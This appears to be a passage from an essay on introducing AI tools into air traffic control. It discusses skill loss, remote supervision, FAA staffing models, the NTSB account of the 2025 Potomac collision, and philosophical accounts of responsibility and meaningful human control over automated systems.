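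Other studies are mostly reassuring but no more conclusive. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) followed doctors at one centre for three years and found no decline in examinations without AI. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that doctors who had trained with AI later did better work, but the study included only six doctors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of skill loss only in the Polish study by Budzyń and colleagues, who have since described that study as a way of generating hypotheses.

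So it is not yet clear that AI caused these doctors to lose skill, and three months of colonoscopy can't show how ten years of supervising traffic would affect a controller. Bainbridge is also concerned that, while the people who monitor a newly automated plant can draw on their experience of running it by hand, their successors will have no such experience.

The precautions are fairly easy to take in any case. In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend scheduled work with the AI switched off and separate records of performance with and without it. Bainbridge likewise proposed a short period of manual control in every shift. Operators may welcome this, since those at one automated plant Bainbridge knew of switched to manual control at night unless managers were there. For controllers, however, practice on quiet shifts preserves only the skills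 that quiet traffic requires. They would need a simulator to practise for a failure in heavy traffic, because switching off the AI in a busy sector would create the danger they were training for.

### One person, several towers or vehicles

Employers can also use remote supervision to turn spare time into extra work. A remote tower replaces the view from the windows with cameras and screens, so one controller can in principle run several quiet airports. In 2016 trials, the Irish aviation authority had single controllers in Dublin handle Cork and Shannon airports at the same time in light traffic.

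Average workload is a poor guide here because it doesn't show how often two places need attention at once. Suppose each of two airports needs the controller's full attention for 20 minutes an hour, at random times. That adds up to only 40 minutes of work, but both airports will need attention at the same time for an average of nearly 7 minutes an hour. Planners can avoid many of these clashes by spacing out the flights, but not the ones that emergencies cause.

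For robots and vehicles, researchers use a measure called *fan-out*, the number that one person can supervise:

fan-out = 1 + (time a vehicle can run unattended ÷ time it then needs from the person).

A vehicle that drives for 19 minutes and then needs 1 minute of help gives a fan-out of 20. If the supervisor also needs a minute to work out where the vehicle is and what has stopped it, the fan-out drops to about 10. Both figures assume that no two vehicles need help at the same time. With 10 vehicles that each need help 5 per cent of the time, independently of one another, two or more need it at once about 9 per cent of the time. A storm or a network fault could stop all 10 together. Such overlaps are tolerable when vehicles can wait safely, which is why one person can supervise more cars than aircraft.

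Remote supervision may be harder when hazards can come from more positions. In a laboratory experiment, Wang, Xing and colleagues (*Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, 2026) had 18 people watch one simulated car or drone at a time through four camera views. After about ten seconds, up to three other vehicles converged on it. Participants reported a higher workload and lower situation awareness with the drone, where hazards could come from 14 positions at three heights, than with the car, where they could come from eight positions at one height. A vest that vibrated to show the direction of the hazard improved situation awareness without adding to workload.

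The participants rated their own awareness, and such ratings tend to reflect confidence more than accurate knowledge. The hazards also came too soon for anyone to get bored. The participants watched only one vehicle, so the experiment can't show how awareness falls as more are added. In this set-up, a drone starts 50 metres away and approaches at 15 metres per second, so it arrives in just over 3 seconds. Someone watching ten vehicles would usually be looking at another one, so the vehicle has to avoid such collisions by itself. The supervisor can help with slower problems, such as a blocked road.

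### Moving tasks as the workload changes

All these examples assume a fixed division of work. *Adaptive automation* changes the division during the shift, giving the machine more to do when the person is overloaded and less when the person is underloaded. The trigger can be an event such as a surge in traffic, a decline in the person's performance, or a physiological sign. A decline in performance is a late trigger, because the person is already in difficulty by then.

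Aricò and colleagues tested an adaptive air traffic display, triggered by EEG, on 12 student controllers near the end of their training in Toulouse. Each student handled two 15-minute scenarios, one with the adaptive system and one without, and traffic in both began light and ended heavy. When the EEG indicated a high workload, the display showed only critical alerts, highlighted the aircraft whose pilot was calling, made collision warnings more conspicuous and hid aircraft that would not enter the sector. The system switched on mostly in heavy traffic and reduced the students' workload.

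Di Flumeri and colleagues instead had the system lower the level of automation when their 14 controllers' vigilance fell, so the controllers had to do more by hand. The controllers stayed more involved than when the automation remained at its highest level.

Both results are promising, but neither shows that measuring brain activity was necessary, because each experiment compared the adaptive system only with no adaptation. A system that changed the display whenever there were more than 12 aircraft, or returned some tasks to the controller every 20 minutes, might have worked as well without electrodes. Conklin and colleagues favour this approach for submarines. They would estimate the crew's workload from data the vessel already collects, such as the number of nearby ships and how often it has manoeuvred in the past hour. Grzeszczuk and colleagues warn that staff may fear their employer will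 use body sensors to judge them and weed them out, and this approach avoids that problem. Its weakness is that the same traffic may overload a new controller and barely occupy an experienced one.

### Changing who does what at the busiest moment

Any trigger based on workload can also make the system unstable, because the automation changes the workload that triggers it. Suppose the AI tool from the merged sector switches on when the controller's load reaches 80 per cent and off when it falls below 70. Once the tool is on, the load drops to 60 per cent, so the tool switches off and the load returns to 80. To prevent this, the designer has to set the lower threshold below 60 per cent.

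Handing tasks to the AI also takes time, because the controller has to learn which tasks it has taken and what it is doing with them. If this takes 90 seconds and the AI then saves 18 seconds per aircraft, the controller needs five aircraft to break even. At 53 aircraft an hour, that takes nearly six minutes. In a five-minute peak, when the controller is busiest, the handover would take more time than the AI saved.

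People may also refuse the AI's help. Bainbridge quotes an early observation that operators let the computer do most of the work when loads were light but "stepped in [and] over-rode" it much more often when loads were heavy. They may have been right to do so if they trusted their own judgement more when errors mattered. But if their employer had counted on the computer to handle the peak load, the operators would be doing that work alone and checking the computer as well.

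Confusion about who is doing a task may be worse than either. If the controller thinks the AI is watching an aircraft's descent but the AI has just handed that task back, nobody is watching it. Two controllers who share a sector can have the same misunderstanding, but they can ask each other.

The designer can reduce these problems by moving tasks before the peak. Traffic forecasts often show a surge half an hour ahead, when the controller still has time for a proper briefing. The controller can also decide when to hand over a task, though people who are absorbed in a problem may do so too late. Moving a few whole tasks, such as checking every altitude, is probably safer than dividing each task differently from minute to minute. If the AI fails during a surge, the controller needs a list already on the screen of what the AI was doing for each aircraft, because there will be no time to ask.

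## Staffing shortages and AI assistance

Moving tasks between a controller and an AI during a shift assumes that a controller is at the position. Many American facilities are short of controllers, which gives their employer a reason to hand work to AI whether or not AI is suited to it. That reason is stronger when the shortage is larger. In 2026 the FAA's estimate of the shortage fell by well over a thousand controllers, although its workforce had hardly changed.

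### How the FAA calculates a staffing target

The FAA sets a target for each of its 313 air traffic facilities. The National Academies' *The Air Traffic Controller Workforce Imperative* (2025), a study that Congress ordered, describes the main method:

1. Estimate how much work the traffic creates in each 15-minute period of a year, and so how many positions need a controller.
2. Convert those positions into eight-hour shifts, leaving room for meals and rest breaks.
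3. Find how many controllers the facility needs on a busy day, meaning one with more traffic than 90 per cent of days.
4. Multiply by the *availability factor*, which is how many controllers the facility has to employ for each one it needs on the day.

The factor is well above 1 because people have days off. A five-day week alone makes it 7 ÷ 5 = 1.4, and leave, training and other duties raise it further. Using a factor of 1.87 amounts to assuming that each controller is available for traffic on 365 ÷ 1.87 = 195 days a year, while using 2.14 amounts to assuming 171 days.

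The FAA's *The Air Traffic Controller Workforce Plan 2026*, which covers 2026 to 2028, cut the factor from 2.14 to 1.87 and set a national target of 12,563 controllers. With the old factor, other things being equal, the target would have been

12,563 × 2.14 ÷ 1.87 ≈ 14,400.

The real figure would probably be somewhat lower, because not every facility's target depends on the factor. The FAA has used a second method that divides a facility's yearly hours on position by 1,040 (5 hours × 208 shifts), so that the average controller spends no more than five hours of a shift on position. A third method sets a minimum crew for small facilities. Each facility's target is the highest of the three results.

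Suppose, with invented numbers, that a facility needs 30 controllers on a busy day and its controllers spend 60,000 hours a year on position. The main method gives 64 controllers with the old factor and 56 with the new one, while the five-hour method gives 58 in both cases. The target is the higher of the two results, so it falls from 64 to 58. In 2024 the five-hour method set the target at 38 per cent of all facilities and 78 per cent of the largest ones.

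### How many controllers are missing

The size of the shortage depends on the target and on who counts as a controller. In April 2026 the FAA had about 11,000 certified controllers. About 1,000 more had qualified elsewhere and were retraining after a transfer. The National Academies explain that the FAA's traditional target covers both groups, though the agency now describes its target of 12,563 as a number of certified controllers.

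| Measure | Target | Controllers counted | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| New factor, including transfers | 12,563 | 12,000 | About 600 |
| New factor, certified only | 12,563 | 11,000 | About 1,600 |
| Old factor, certified only | 14,400 | 11,000 | About 3,400 |
| The union's figure, June 2025 | About 14,600 (implied) | 10,800 | About 3,800 |

The FAA calls the new factor a more accurate estimate of the time controllers have for traffic. It is closer to the factors in the traditional model, which used 1.76 until 2023 and then 1.82. Controllers have averaged 208 shifts a year with some time on position, more than the 195 days the new factor implies. However, that average may include overtime shifts, and a staffing target shouldn't depend on routine overtime.

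The union's figure matches the one from a different model, which the FAA's operations staff developed with the union. That model starts from a survey of facility managers and allows more time for leave, training and other duties. In 2024 it gave a target of 14,633, compared with 12,242 from the traditional model.

The National Academies preferred the traditional model, though they thought it might allow too little time for other duties, while the joint model probably allows too much. They argued that the shortage doesn't show the traditional model is wrong, because the FAA didn't follow it. Between 2013 and 2023, the agency hired only about two-thirds of the controllers required under that model, partly because of government shutdowns and the pandemic.

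NATCA, the controllers' union, rejected the study the day it came out. In *National Academies of Sciences Report Doubles Down on Failed Controller Staffing Model* (2025), the union called the traditional staffing model the root cause of the crisis and said that more than 41 per cent of certified controllers were working ten-hour days, six days a week.

The FAA hired a third fewer people than it needed under the model, so the model can hardly be the root cause of the shortage. But the union has a point about the staffing target, because nobody has shown that a facility that meets it is safe. The National Academies could not validate either model with the data they had. They proposed using safety data the FAA already collects to compare close calls at facilities near their staffing targets with those at facilities well above or below them.

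Controllers are also unevenly distributed among facilities, which national totals don't show. About 30 per cent of facilities are more than 10 per cent below their staffing targets, and another 30 per cent are more than 10 per cent above. In September 2025 the approach control centre for New York had 112 certified controllers against a target of 160, while the small facility at Reading had 17 against a target of 11. Much of the benefit of a tool that saved every controller a little time would therefore go to facilities that already had enough staff.

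### An extra hour on position

The FAA has covered staffing gaps with overtime. Its spending on controllers' overtime rose from $53 million in 2013 to $259 million in 2025, and the overtime rate rose from 1.7 to 7.3 per cent. In 2024 controllers worked 2.2 million hours of overtime, an average of 167 hours each, according to Shepardson (2025). The agency concedes in its plan that this level of overtime far exceeds any reasonable use and leads to fatigue and burnout.

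The FAA (2026) promised that its plan would erase the controller shortage, but hiring alone won't do that by 2028. The agency intends to take on 6,900 trainees in three years, but it expects to lose 5,307 people over the same period, more than half of them trainees who don't finish. It forecasts 11,312 certified controllers at the end of the 2028 fiscal year, only about 600 more than in 2025 and still about 1,250 below the target.

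The FAA hopes to make up the rest by raising the average time controllers spend on position from 4.0 hours per shift in 2025 to more than 5. That year they also averaged 1.2 hours on other duties and 2.3 hours available but not working traffic, not counting an hour for lunch and breaks. By simple proportion, 11,000 controllers working 4.6 hours on position would supply as many hours as 12,563 working 4.

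Better scheduling could probably solve part of the staffing problem. Local managers at air traffic facilities still draw up rosters by hand, and overtime is common even at facilities with enough staff. The FAA acquired scheduling software and began testing it in 2012, but never put it into general use. Drawing up rosters is a good task to give a computer, which can check thousands of combinations against the rules on rest, and a manager can correct a bad roster before anyone works it.

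But not every hour counted in the proportion is equally useful. A controller who is free at two in the afternoon can't cover a rush at eight in the evening. Some free controllers also serve as a reserve that a supervisor can call on when a colleague has too much to do. A schedule that moves them all onto positions leaves no reserve. On the night of the January 2025 collision over Washington, the tower had such a reserve but didn't use it.

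### The collision over the Potomac

At about 8:48 p.m. on 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and a regional jet collided near Reagan National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard. The jet was PSA Airlines flight 5342 from Wichita. The helicopter, call sign PAT25, was on a flight to evaluate its pilot, who was using night vision goggles.

One controller was working both local control, which handles aircraft landing and taking off, and helicopter control. According to the NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the tower had combined the two positions since 3:40 p.m. and had staffed them separately for only about 80 minutes all day. Under its written procedures, helicopter control "should normally be de-combined" until 9:30 p.m. on weekdays. The wording was stronger in 2016, when the rule was that the position "must be open", as Soper (2026) recounted in *Midair Collision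 Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*. By the night of the accident, supervisors no longer had to record when they combined the positions or why.

Traffic rose and fell, then rose again.

| Time before the collision | Aircraft the controller was handling | Helicopters among them |
|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 8 | 3 |
| 13 minutes | 10 | 5 |
| 7 minutes | 8 | 4 |
| 3½ minutes | 10 | 4 |
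| 90 seconds | 12 | 5 |

The controller felt "a little overwhelmed" around the time of the first peak and considered asking for the positions to be split. Then a helicopter left the airspace and the work seemed manageable again. The controller later told investigators that two more helicopters would have prompted the request.

Arriving aircraft were also too close together. The tower had asked for 4 miles between them to leave room for departures, but 9 of the 16 arrivals since 8:15 had less. To make space, the controller asked flight 5342 to switch from runway 1 to runway 33. The approach to runway 33 crosses a helicopter route along the river, where helicopters were supposed to stay at or below 200 feet.

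About two minutes before the collision, when the aircraft were 6.5 nautical miles apart, the controller told the helicopter crew about the jet. The instructor replied that they had it in sight and asked for *visual separation*, in which a pilot who can see another aircraft takes responsibility for avoiding it. The controller agreed. Investigators think the instructor was looking at a different aircraft, since several were lined up for runway 1 and looked like a cluster of lights. Poor radio reception had also cut the word "circling" from the controller's message, so the crew missed a clue that the jet would come from the side.

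The controller turned to other aircraft and never told the jet's pilots about the helicopter. In the last two minutes the controller and pilots made 29 transmissions, and radio calls took up 60 per cent of the controller's time. An assistant controller, whose main duty was to watch for conflicts, was writing down what the helicopters were doing.

The tower's conflict alert came on 26 seconds before the collision, when the aircraft were 1.6 miles apart. About six seconds later, the controller asked the helicopter's crew whether they had the jet in sight, then told them to pass behind it. Someone in the helicopter pressed a microphone switch during that instruction and blocked the words "pass behind that". The instructor again reported the traffic in sight. The aircraft collided at about 278 feet. The helicopter's altimeter was probably reading about 100 feet too low, so its crew would have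 believed they were under the altitude limit.

### Frequent alerts and a long shift

Conflict alerts were so common at this tower that one was audible during 18 of the controller's transmissions in the last half-hour. Three separate algorithms can trigger the alert, some by predicting paths and some by checking where the aircraft are now, but the alert looks and sounds the same each time. The controller therefore has to work out how serious each conflict is, as NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy explained in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*. Homendy cited research estimating that 81 to 87 per cent of conflict alerts are nuisances. In the study described earlier, the en route controllers who coped well with false alerts faced a rate of 45 per cent, though the two studies may have counted differently.

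The NTSB recommended alerts that reflect severity. Such alerts might have given the controller a few more seconds, but the larger failure was that the controller responded by asking the helicopter a question. Procedures called for a safety alert to both aircraft, with positions and, if possible, a way to avoid the collision. Investigators concluded that a proper alert could have let either crew avoid it. They also noted that asking the question took less thought than issuing a full alert, which has to include a direction, a distance and an action. Software could prepare the alert in advance, though the controller would have almost no time to check it.

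The supervisor was responsible for deciding when to split the positions. By the time of the collision, the supervisor had worked various positions for more than four hours, and the supervisory position for over two. Controllers have an agreed limit of two hours without a break, but it doesn't cover supervisors. The supervisor later recalled the tower handling only "one helicopter at a time", when there had been as many as five. The NTSB concluded that long duty and complacency had probably reduced the supervisor's alertness. It recommended time limits for supervisors and a tool to help them assess risk as conditions change.

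Such a tool could be simple. A program that counted aircraft and suggested splitting the positions when the count reached ten would have prompted the split 13 minutes before the collision, in time for someone to come back from a break. A threshold of twelve would have given 90 seconds' notice, and a handover then might have made things worse. The threshold would need testing, because controllers would soon ignore a prompt that appeared every evening.

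### What investigators did not blame on staffing

The NTSB's investigators found that the tower had enough people on duty on the night of the accident, although it was below its staffing target. A leaked internal FAA report had described the staffing as "not normal" soon after the accident, according to Flying's *Abnormal ATC Staffing Conditions in Tower During D.C. Midair*. Three certified controllers and a trainee were on a break outside the control room. The decision to combine the positions "was not the result of insufficient staffing", and the supervisor could have split them. Some controllers preferred to work the positions combined in light traffic because they had the whole picture and did not have to coordinate with a colleague. Investigators also thought it unlikely that the controllers or the supervisor were short of sleep.

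The NTSB still included workload in its statement of probable cause. It first listed the FAA's placement of a helicopter route so close to a runway approach, the FAA's failure to act on recommendations, and the system's overreliance on visual separation. It also cited the tower team's loss of situation awareness under the high workload of the combined positions. The contributing factors included an unsustainable arrival rate and airline schedules that regularly strained the tower's staff.

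The accident is therefore poor evidence that hiring more controllers would have saved those 67 people. It is better evidence that fewer controllers may be working the traffic than are on duty. At LaGuardia, too, one controller was covering two radio frequencies even though the tower had its normal crew. An employer can fill every vacancy and still have one person doing two jobs at a critical moment if nobody notices that the traffic has become too much for one person.

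### Can AI let fewer people do the job?

During a staffing shortage, AI can let fewer controllers handle the same traffic only if it reduces the work that each aircraft creates. The reduction has to come at the busiest times and in whichever task limits how many aircraft a controller can handle. The smaller staff also has to be able to cope when the AI fails, and neither extra traffic nor checking the AI can use up the time saved.

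AI can reduce the work per case. In the Swedish breast-screening trial, it removed 44 per cent of the readings. There is less evidence for air traffic control. The FAA expects electronic flight strips and text messages between controllers and pilots to reduce workload, but its plan doesn't include an estimate of how much. Its traditional staffing model couldn't easily reflect a reduction, because the model's estimates of how long each task takes date from 2008 for towers, 2009 for approach control and 2015 for en route centres. The National Academies found that the current models don't predict the effects of new technology.

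Reducing work at quiet times often doesn't reduce the number of people a facility needs. Suppose a facility has enough work to fill 5.8 positions at its peak and 2.4 at other times. It needs six controllers at the peak and three otherwise. A tool that cuts peak work by 3 per cent and off-peak work by 30 per cent reduces the workload to 5.6 and 1.7 positions. The facility then needs only two controllers off-peak, but the one it can spare is probably among the six it still needs at the peak.

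At very quiet facilities, a rule sets the staffing. American facilities generally need at least two controllers at all times, so a tool that halved the work at three in the morning would not reduce the number needed. A remote tower could reduce it by pooling the minimum crews of several airports, even if each aircraft took as much work as before. The National Academies give the example of two quiet airports that each need two controllers overnight, where two people in a shared remote tower might cover both.

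The task that limits capacity may also be one that the AI doesn't help with. If each aircraft takes 60 seconds of radio time, one frequency can serve at most 60 aircraft an hour, however fast the software handles other tasks. The Washington controller was on the radio for most of the last two minutes. A program that recorded the helicopters' movements would have freed the assistant to watch the traffic, which might have mattered a great deal that night, but it would not have shortened the controller's radio calls.

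Reducing peak traffic may be more promising. Reagan National had a limit of 67 scheduled flights an hour, but some airlines bunched theirs around the turn of the hour, and the actual number sometimes reached 80 or more. Spreading those flights out to 67 an hour would cut traffic in the busiest period by about a sixth without changing how anyone controls an aircraft. The approach control centre had owned software for spacing out arrivals for at least ten years before the accident but had never activated it. SMART, the FAA's AI planning tool, is meant to smooth traffic in a similar way. If it works, it could help an understaffed tower more than an AI assistant inside the tower would.

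Whether a smaller staff can cope with a failure depends partly on how long the failure lasts. For the first minutes, the danger is the overload described earlier. After that, planners can hold flights on the ground, so a failure of a few hours mostly causes delays. But if the FAA let staff numbers fall by a tenth and then had to withdraw a tool for a year because of a security flaw, it couldn't quickly hire replacements. From the first job offer, a new controller takes an average of at least 4.8 years to certify at an en route centre, and 5.5 years at the largest terminal facilities. There would have to be fewer flights, or controllers would have to work more overtime.

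The time AI saves is also hard to protect. Airline take-offs and landings at Reagan National rose from about 175,000 in 1991 to 294,000 in 2024. In 2023 the approach control centre asked to reduce the arrival rate, for example from 36 an hour to 32 in good weather on runway 1. District management called the request "too political", according to the tower's operations manager. More flights would probably soon use up any spare capacity at such an airport. Handling more flights per controller may be worthwhile, but an employer can't count the same saving as both extra flights and fewer staff. Learning to use the AI and checking its output also take up some of the time saved.

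The argument can therefore hold at a particular facility with a particular tool, but only after someone has measured the peak workload, including the work of checking the tool's output, and rehearsed a tool failure with the smaller crew. It doesn't justify lowering a national staffing target in advance. The FAA attributes its lower target to a new estimate of controllers' time, and its plan doesn't reduce staffing on account of AI.

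### Imperfect AI in an understaffed tower

These tests compare AI with a properly staffed service. People who want to introduce it sooner can reply that many facilities are understaffed, so the realistic comparison is with a controller on a sixth ten-hour day, perhaps working two positions. An AI tool that would add nothing to a rested, complete team might still help that controller a great deal.

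Suppose, with invented numbers, that a full and rested team overlooks 2 dangerous conflicts in every 10,000, a short-handed team overlooks 6, and a short-handed team with AI overlooks 4. A regulator who insists that the team with AI match the full team will reject the tool. If the shortage lasts five more years, the short-handed team will overlook 6 in every 10,000 during that time instead of 4, though nobody will be able to trace a particular accident to the regulator's decision.

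The reasoning is sound if the numbers are right, but they are hard to know. Tired and busy people are the least likely to catch an AI's mistakes, so a trial with rested volunteers could make the tool look better than it would be in an understaffed tower. The FAA could also limit traffic to what its staff can handle safely, as it already does when it is short of people. But this delays passengers, and some will drive instead, which is more dangerous than flying.

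An AI tool that helps a facility cope with a staffing shortage may also make the shortage permanent, because managers will find it harder to argue for more staff. The FAA could guard against this by calculating each facility's staffing target as if the tool didn't exist, until a trial has shown what the facility can safely do with fewer people. If the FAA does this, there is a strong case for helping understaffed towers now, especially with tools that add a check and leave the controller's other tasks unchanged.

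### Crew sizes in reactors and cockpits

Regulators in two other fields have already had to decide how far automation can justify a smaller crew. In nuclear power, American rules require four licensed operators, two of them senior, for a single running reactor, and the rules did not cover control rooms with more than two reactors. The American company NuScale designed a plant with up to 12 small reactors, all controlled from one room. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission first accepted six licensed operators for all 12. In 2021 it approved a plan for three, which NuScale had supported with simulator tests of demanding events.

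The reactors' design made this possible as much as the automation did. They are meant to shut down and stay cool without operator action, outside electricity or extra water. If the control system failed, three people would have time to work out what had happened, because little would depend on what they did in the first hours. No NuScale plant is running yet, so no crew has tried this arrangement in a working plant.

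The commission's newer framework for advanced reactors, Part 53, which it first proposed in 2024, replaces fixed crew sizes with a staffing plan for each plant. The company must justify its plan by analysing the tasks people would have to perform. Operator licensing can be simpler at plants whose safety doesn't depend on operators' actions.

Europe has been more cautious about airliners. On the longest flights, airlines carry three or four pilots so that two can stay at the controls while the others rest. Manufacturers had proposed leaving one pilot at the controls during the cruise, which would allow a crew of two. A study commissioned by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency concluded in 2025 that nobody could yet show this to be as safe as current practice with today's cockpits. The pilot at the controls might fall ill or asleep, and would have nobody to catch an error. The resting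 pilot might need several minutes after waking to think clearly.

A second pilot backs up both the automation and the first pilot, so more reliable automation replaces only part of the second pilot's job. The same is true of the second controller in a tower. Air traffic control is more like flying a plane than running a reactor because aircraft can't wait, though controllers have colleagues nearby and can ask planners to hold back traffic. For both cockpits and reactors, the regulator expected anyone who wanted a smaller crew to show that it could handle difficult conditions. The FAA could ask the same of any facility that proposes to cut staff because of AI.

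### Training people and testing tools

A shortage of controllers also slows the training of new ones. Trainees learn much of the job at a working position, with a certified controller beside them. When a facility has few certified controllers, trainees wait longer for their turn or the trainers work overtime. The FAA calls training capacity the main limit on how fast its workforce can grow.

Simulators can relieve some of this pressure. The FAA is installing them for 117 towers and says advanced simulation can shorten training by up to 27 per cent. Training is also a comparatively safe place to use AI, for instance to play the pilots or generate unusual traffic, because a mistake there endangers nobody. AI at working positions could instead add to the pressure, because if a tool handles the routine conflicts, trainees get less practice on the cases that prepare them for hard ones.

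Controllers are needed both to train new staff and to prepare for new tools. They have to try a tool in a simulator, learn where it goes wrong and rehearse working without it, and understaffed facilities have the most difficulty releasing them for this. Managers there may instead rely on tests from better-staffed facilities, where controllers are less tired and traffic may be simpler, or they may introduce the tool with a short briefing and hope that people learn on the job.

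The FAA could include the time controllers spend testing and practising with new tools in its staffing target. If each controller spent three days a year on this, the days available for traffic would fall from 195 to 192, and the target would rise by about 200 controllers. An employer that buys AI to relieve a shortage would therefore need slightly more people at first.

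## What it takes to be responsible for a shared task

Even a well-tested tool in a fully staffed control room will sometimes play a part in an accident. Responsibility for the accident covers several things that can fall on different people, but people often assign all of it to whoever approved the machine's decision.

### Five roles in one decision

Suppose a tool sends routine descent instructions straight to aircraft, and the controller can cancel any of them. A technician in another room watches the error log and can switch the tool off. Last month the technician reported that the tool sometimes ignores aircraft without a flight plan, and a manager chose to leave it running until the next update. Tonight one of its instructions makes an airliner descend into a light aircraft that has no flight plan.

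| | Meaning | Who it falls on here |
|---|---|---|
| Doing the task | Carrying out the work | The tool |
| Authority | The right to make or overrule the decision | The controller |
| Oversight | Watching the machine's work with the power to correct or stop it | The technician |
| Moral responsibility | Being the one who may fairly be asked to answer for the outcome | Mainly the manager |
| Legal liability | Having to pay compensation or face punishment under the law | The employer, which compensates the families |

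The manager is only "mainly" responsible because others may share the responsibility. A controller who saw the light aircraft and did nothing would have to answer for doing nothing, and a technician who thought the fault was dangerous but left the tool on might have to answer for leaving it on.

Someone can also be legally liable for harm without being morally responsible for it. The philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, point out that some kinds of liability, such as strict liability, require only a fairly simple causal link to the harm. Criminal liability usually requires more, including knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. An employer may therefore have to pay for a collision that nobody could have foreseen, even if no court could fairly convict anyone of causing it.

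### The argument from approval

Phillip Buckendorf, whose company makes the FAA's planning tool SMART, told KUNR that the people who receive its recommendations "are the decider, they are the judge". Companies and regulators often rely on an argument of this kind:

1. The machine only recommends.
2. A person approves or rejects each recommendation.
3. Whoever approves a decision is responsible for it.
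4. So a person is responsible for every decision.

The third step is true only if the approval is a real choice. For that, the person must know enough to judge the recommendation, have time to do so, be able to refuse it without penalty, and be able to change the outcome by refusing.

Even an expert may not understand the basis for an AI tool's advice. For example, an air traffic controller may see the instruction "turn right 20 degrees" without seeing which wind forecast the tool used or which aircraft it left out. Gaube and colleagues say that oversight requires both this understanding and the power to act on it. They warn that a badly designed arrangement can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so.

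Simple arithmetic can test the premise that the controller has time to check every suggestion. Suppose a tool makes 30 suggestions an hour and each takes 90 seconds to check. Checking them all takes 45 minutes, but if radio calls, coordination and scanning need 40 minutes, only 20 remain. The controller can check 13 suggestions properly and approve the other 17 unread, or give all 30 a hurried 40 seconds each. Either way, the log will record 30 approvals. If a clearer display cut the time needed for a proper check to 40 seconds, the controller could check all 30, so the premise depends on the design and the traffic as much as on the controller.

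Even when the rules allow a controller to refuse a suggestion, refusing can carry a penalty. If approving takes one second and refusing means spending three minutes on an alternative, a busy controller has a strong reason to approve. The controller has another reason to approve if a manager asks why they reject more suggestions than their colleagues.

The last premise fails when the refusal comes too late. The controller at LaGuardia had full authority over the fire truck and called "stop" about 12 seconds before the collision, but the truck kept going.

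The argument is a good one when all four premises hold. A traffic manager who has two hours to consider a reroute, can see the data behind it and is free to reject it should answer for the choice. When one of the premises fails, someone may still be responsible. In the example with 30 suggestions, whoever decided how many suggestions the tool would make and how many people would check them bears more responsibility than the controller who ran out of time.

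The controller may still have an earlier duty. Van den Hoven has argued that people who work with a system should check beforehand whether it will let them do what they ought to do. Designers must make this check possible. A controller who knows that the suggestions come too fast should report it, and after reporting it twice has done most of what a controller can do.

### The responsibility gap

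The approval argument implies that a person is responsible in every case, but Matthias (2004) argues in *The responsibility gap* that sometimes nobody is.

Matthias begins with the widely accepted condition that people are responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and could freely choose among alternatives. With ordinary machines, the operating manual determines who meets this condition. It describes what the machine will do, so an operator who follows it can predict the results and accepts responsibility for them. If the machine does something else, it is flawed and the manufacturer is responsible.

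A machine that keeps learning after it is sold upsets this division. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in a tower block and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own program since leaving the factory. Nothing was broken either, since a machine that learns by trial and error has to make some errors. Neither the manufacturer nor the operator had enough control to deserve the blame, and Matthias thinks society depends too heavily on such machines to give them up.

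He does not think that having a person check everything solves the problem. One of his examples is a program that diagnoses lung cancer in places with no senior pathologist. If an expert were available to verify each diagnosis, nobody would need the program. The same reasoning applies when an employer buys an AI tool because it has too few controllers.

The argument is weaker for air traffic control than it may look, because developers can train a system and then freeze it, so that it keeps behaving as it did in its tests. Hawk, the Bluebird agent that took the trainees' exam, follows rules that people wrote. A frozen system can still surprise its developers, but they had the chance to test the same system that went into service.

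### Can someone else answer for it?

Several philosophers deny that there is a responsibility gap. Deborah Johnson argued in 2015 that people decide how to assign responsibility as a technology develops, so a gap arises only if they allow one. On this view, the designers, managers and employers who deploy a machine must be accountable for what it does, whether or not they foresaw a particular error.

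Some arithmetic supports the reply. If an employer introduces a tool that makes 200,000 recommendations a year, and 1 in 100,000 is dangerous, the employer can expect about two dangerous recommendations a year, though it can't predict which ones. It has chosen to run that risk, and it can be asked why. Matthias rejects statistics of this kind because they don't guarantee against errors. But people routinely answer for risks without such a guarantee. An airline that lengthens the interval between engine inspections, for example, answers for the added risk even though it doesn't know which engine will fail.

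The reply works less well for blame. Suppose a collision happens even though the employer tested the tool honestly, warned its staff about the known weaknesses and had good evidence that controllers would make more than two such errors a year without it. The employer should explain itself and compensate the families, but it is hard to say that anyone there did wrong. Matthias accepts that such accidents happen. If a technician on Earth loses a remote-controlled Mars vehicle in a sandstorm, nobody is at fault and society bears the cost. So a gap in blame may remain, but people already live with such gaps, and it needn't leave the families without an explanation or money.

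When harm occurs, the developer, the employer and the regulator can each blame the other two. Saying that someone among them should be held responsible doesn't identify a person who could have prevented the harm.

### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven try to identify that person in advance. They take the idea of *meaningful human control* from the debate about autonomous weapons and define it by two conditions that a system must meet.

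The first is *tracking*, which means that the system, including the people in it, must respond to the human reasons that matter in the situation and to the facts those reasons depend on. If those facts had been different in a way that mattered, the system would have behaved differently. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that told wolves from huskies without error, but researchers found that it was responding to the snow in the background of the wolf pictures. A conflict tool could do the same if it learned to turn aircraft at the places where controllers usually turn them, and the fault would not show until the traffic changed.

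The second is *tracing*. At least one person who designs, deploys or uses the system must understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and must also understand that others may rightly hold him or her to account for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that its use is the commanders' business, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. No single person meets both requirements, so the condition fails. The same could easily happen with a software company and an understaffed tower.

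Neither condition requires a person to approve each action. A system can be under meaningful control while nobody is watching it, and having someone press a button every two minutes doesn't guarantee that control. This is the account's main advantage over the approval argument. Its main weakness is that it leaves open which reasons are "relevant" and how much responsiveness is "sufficient", as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledge. The relevant reasons are fairly clear for keeping aircraft apart, but people may disagree about whether a tool tracks the right reasons in deciding which of two airports takes the delays.

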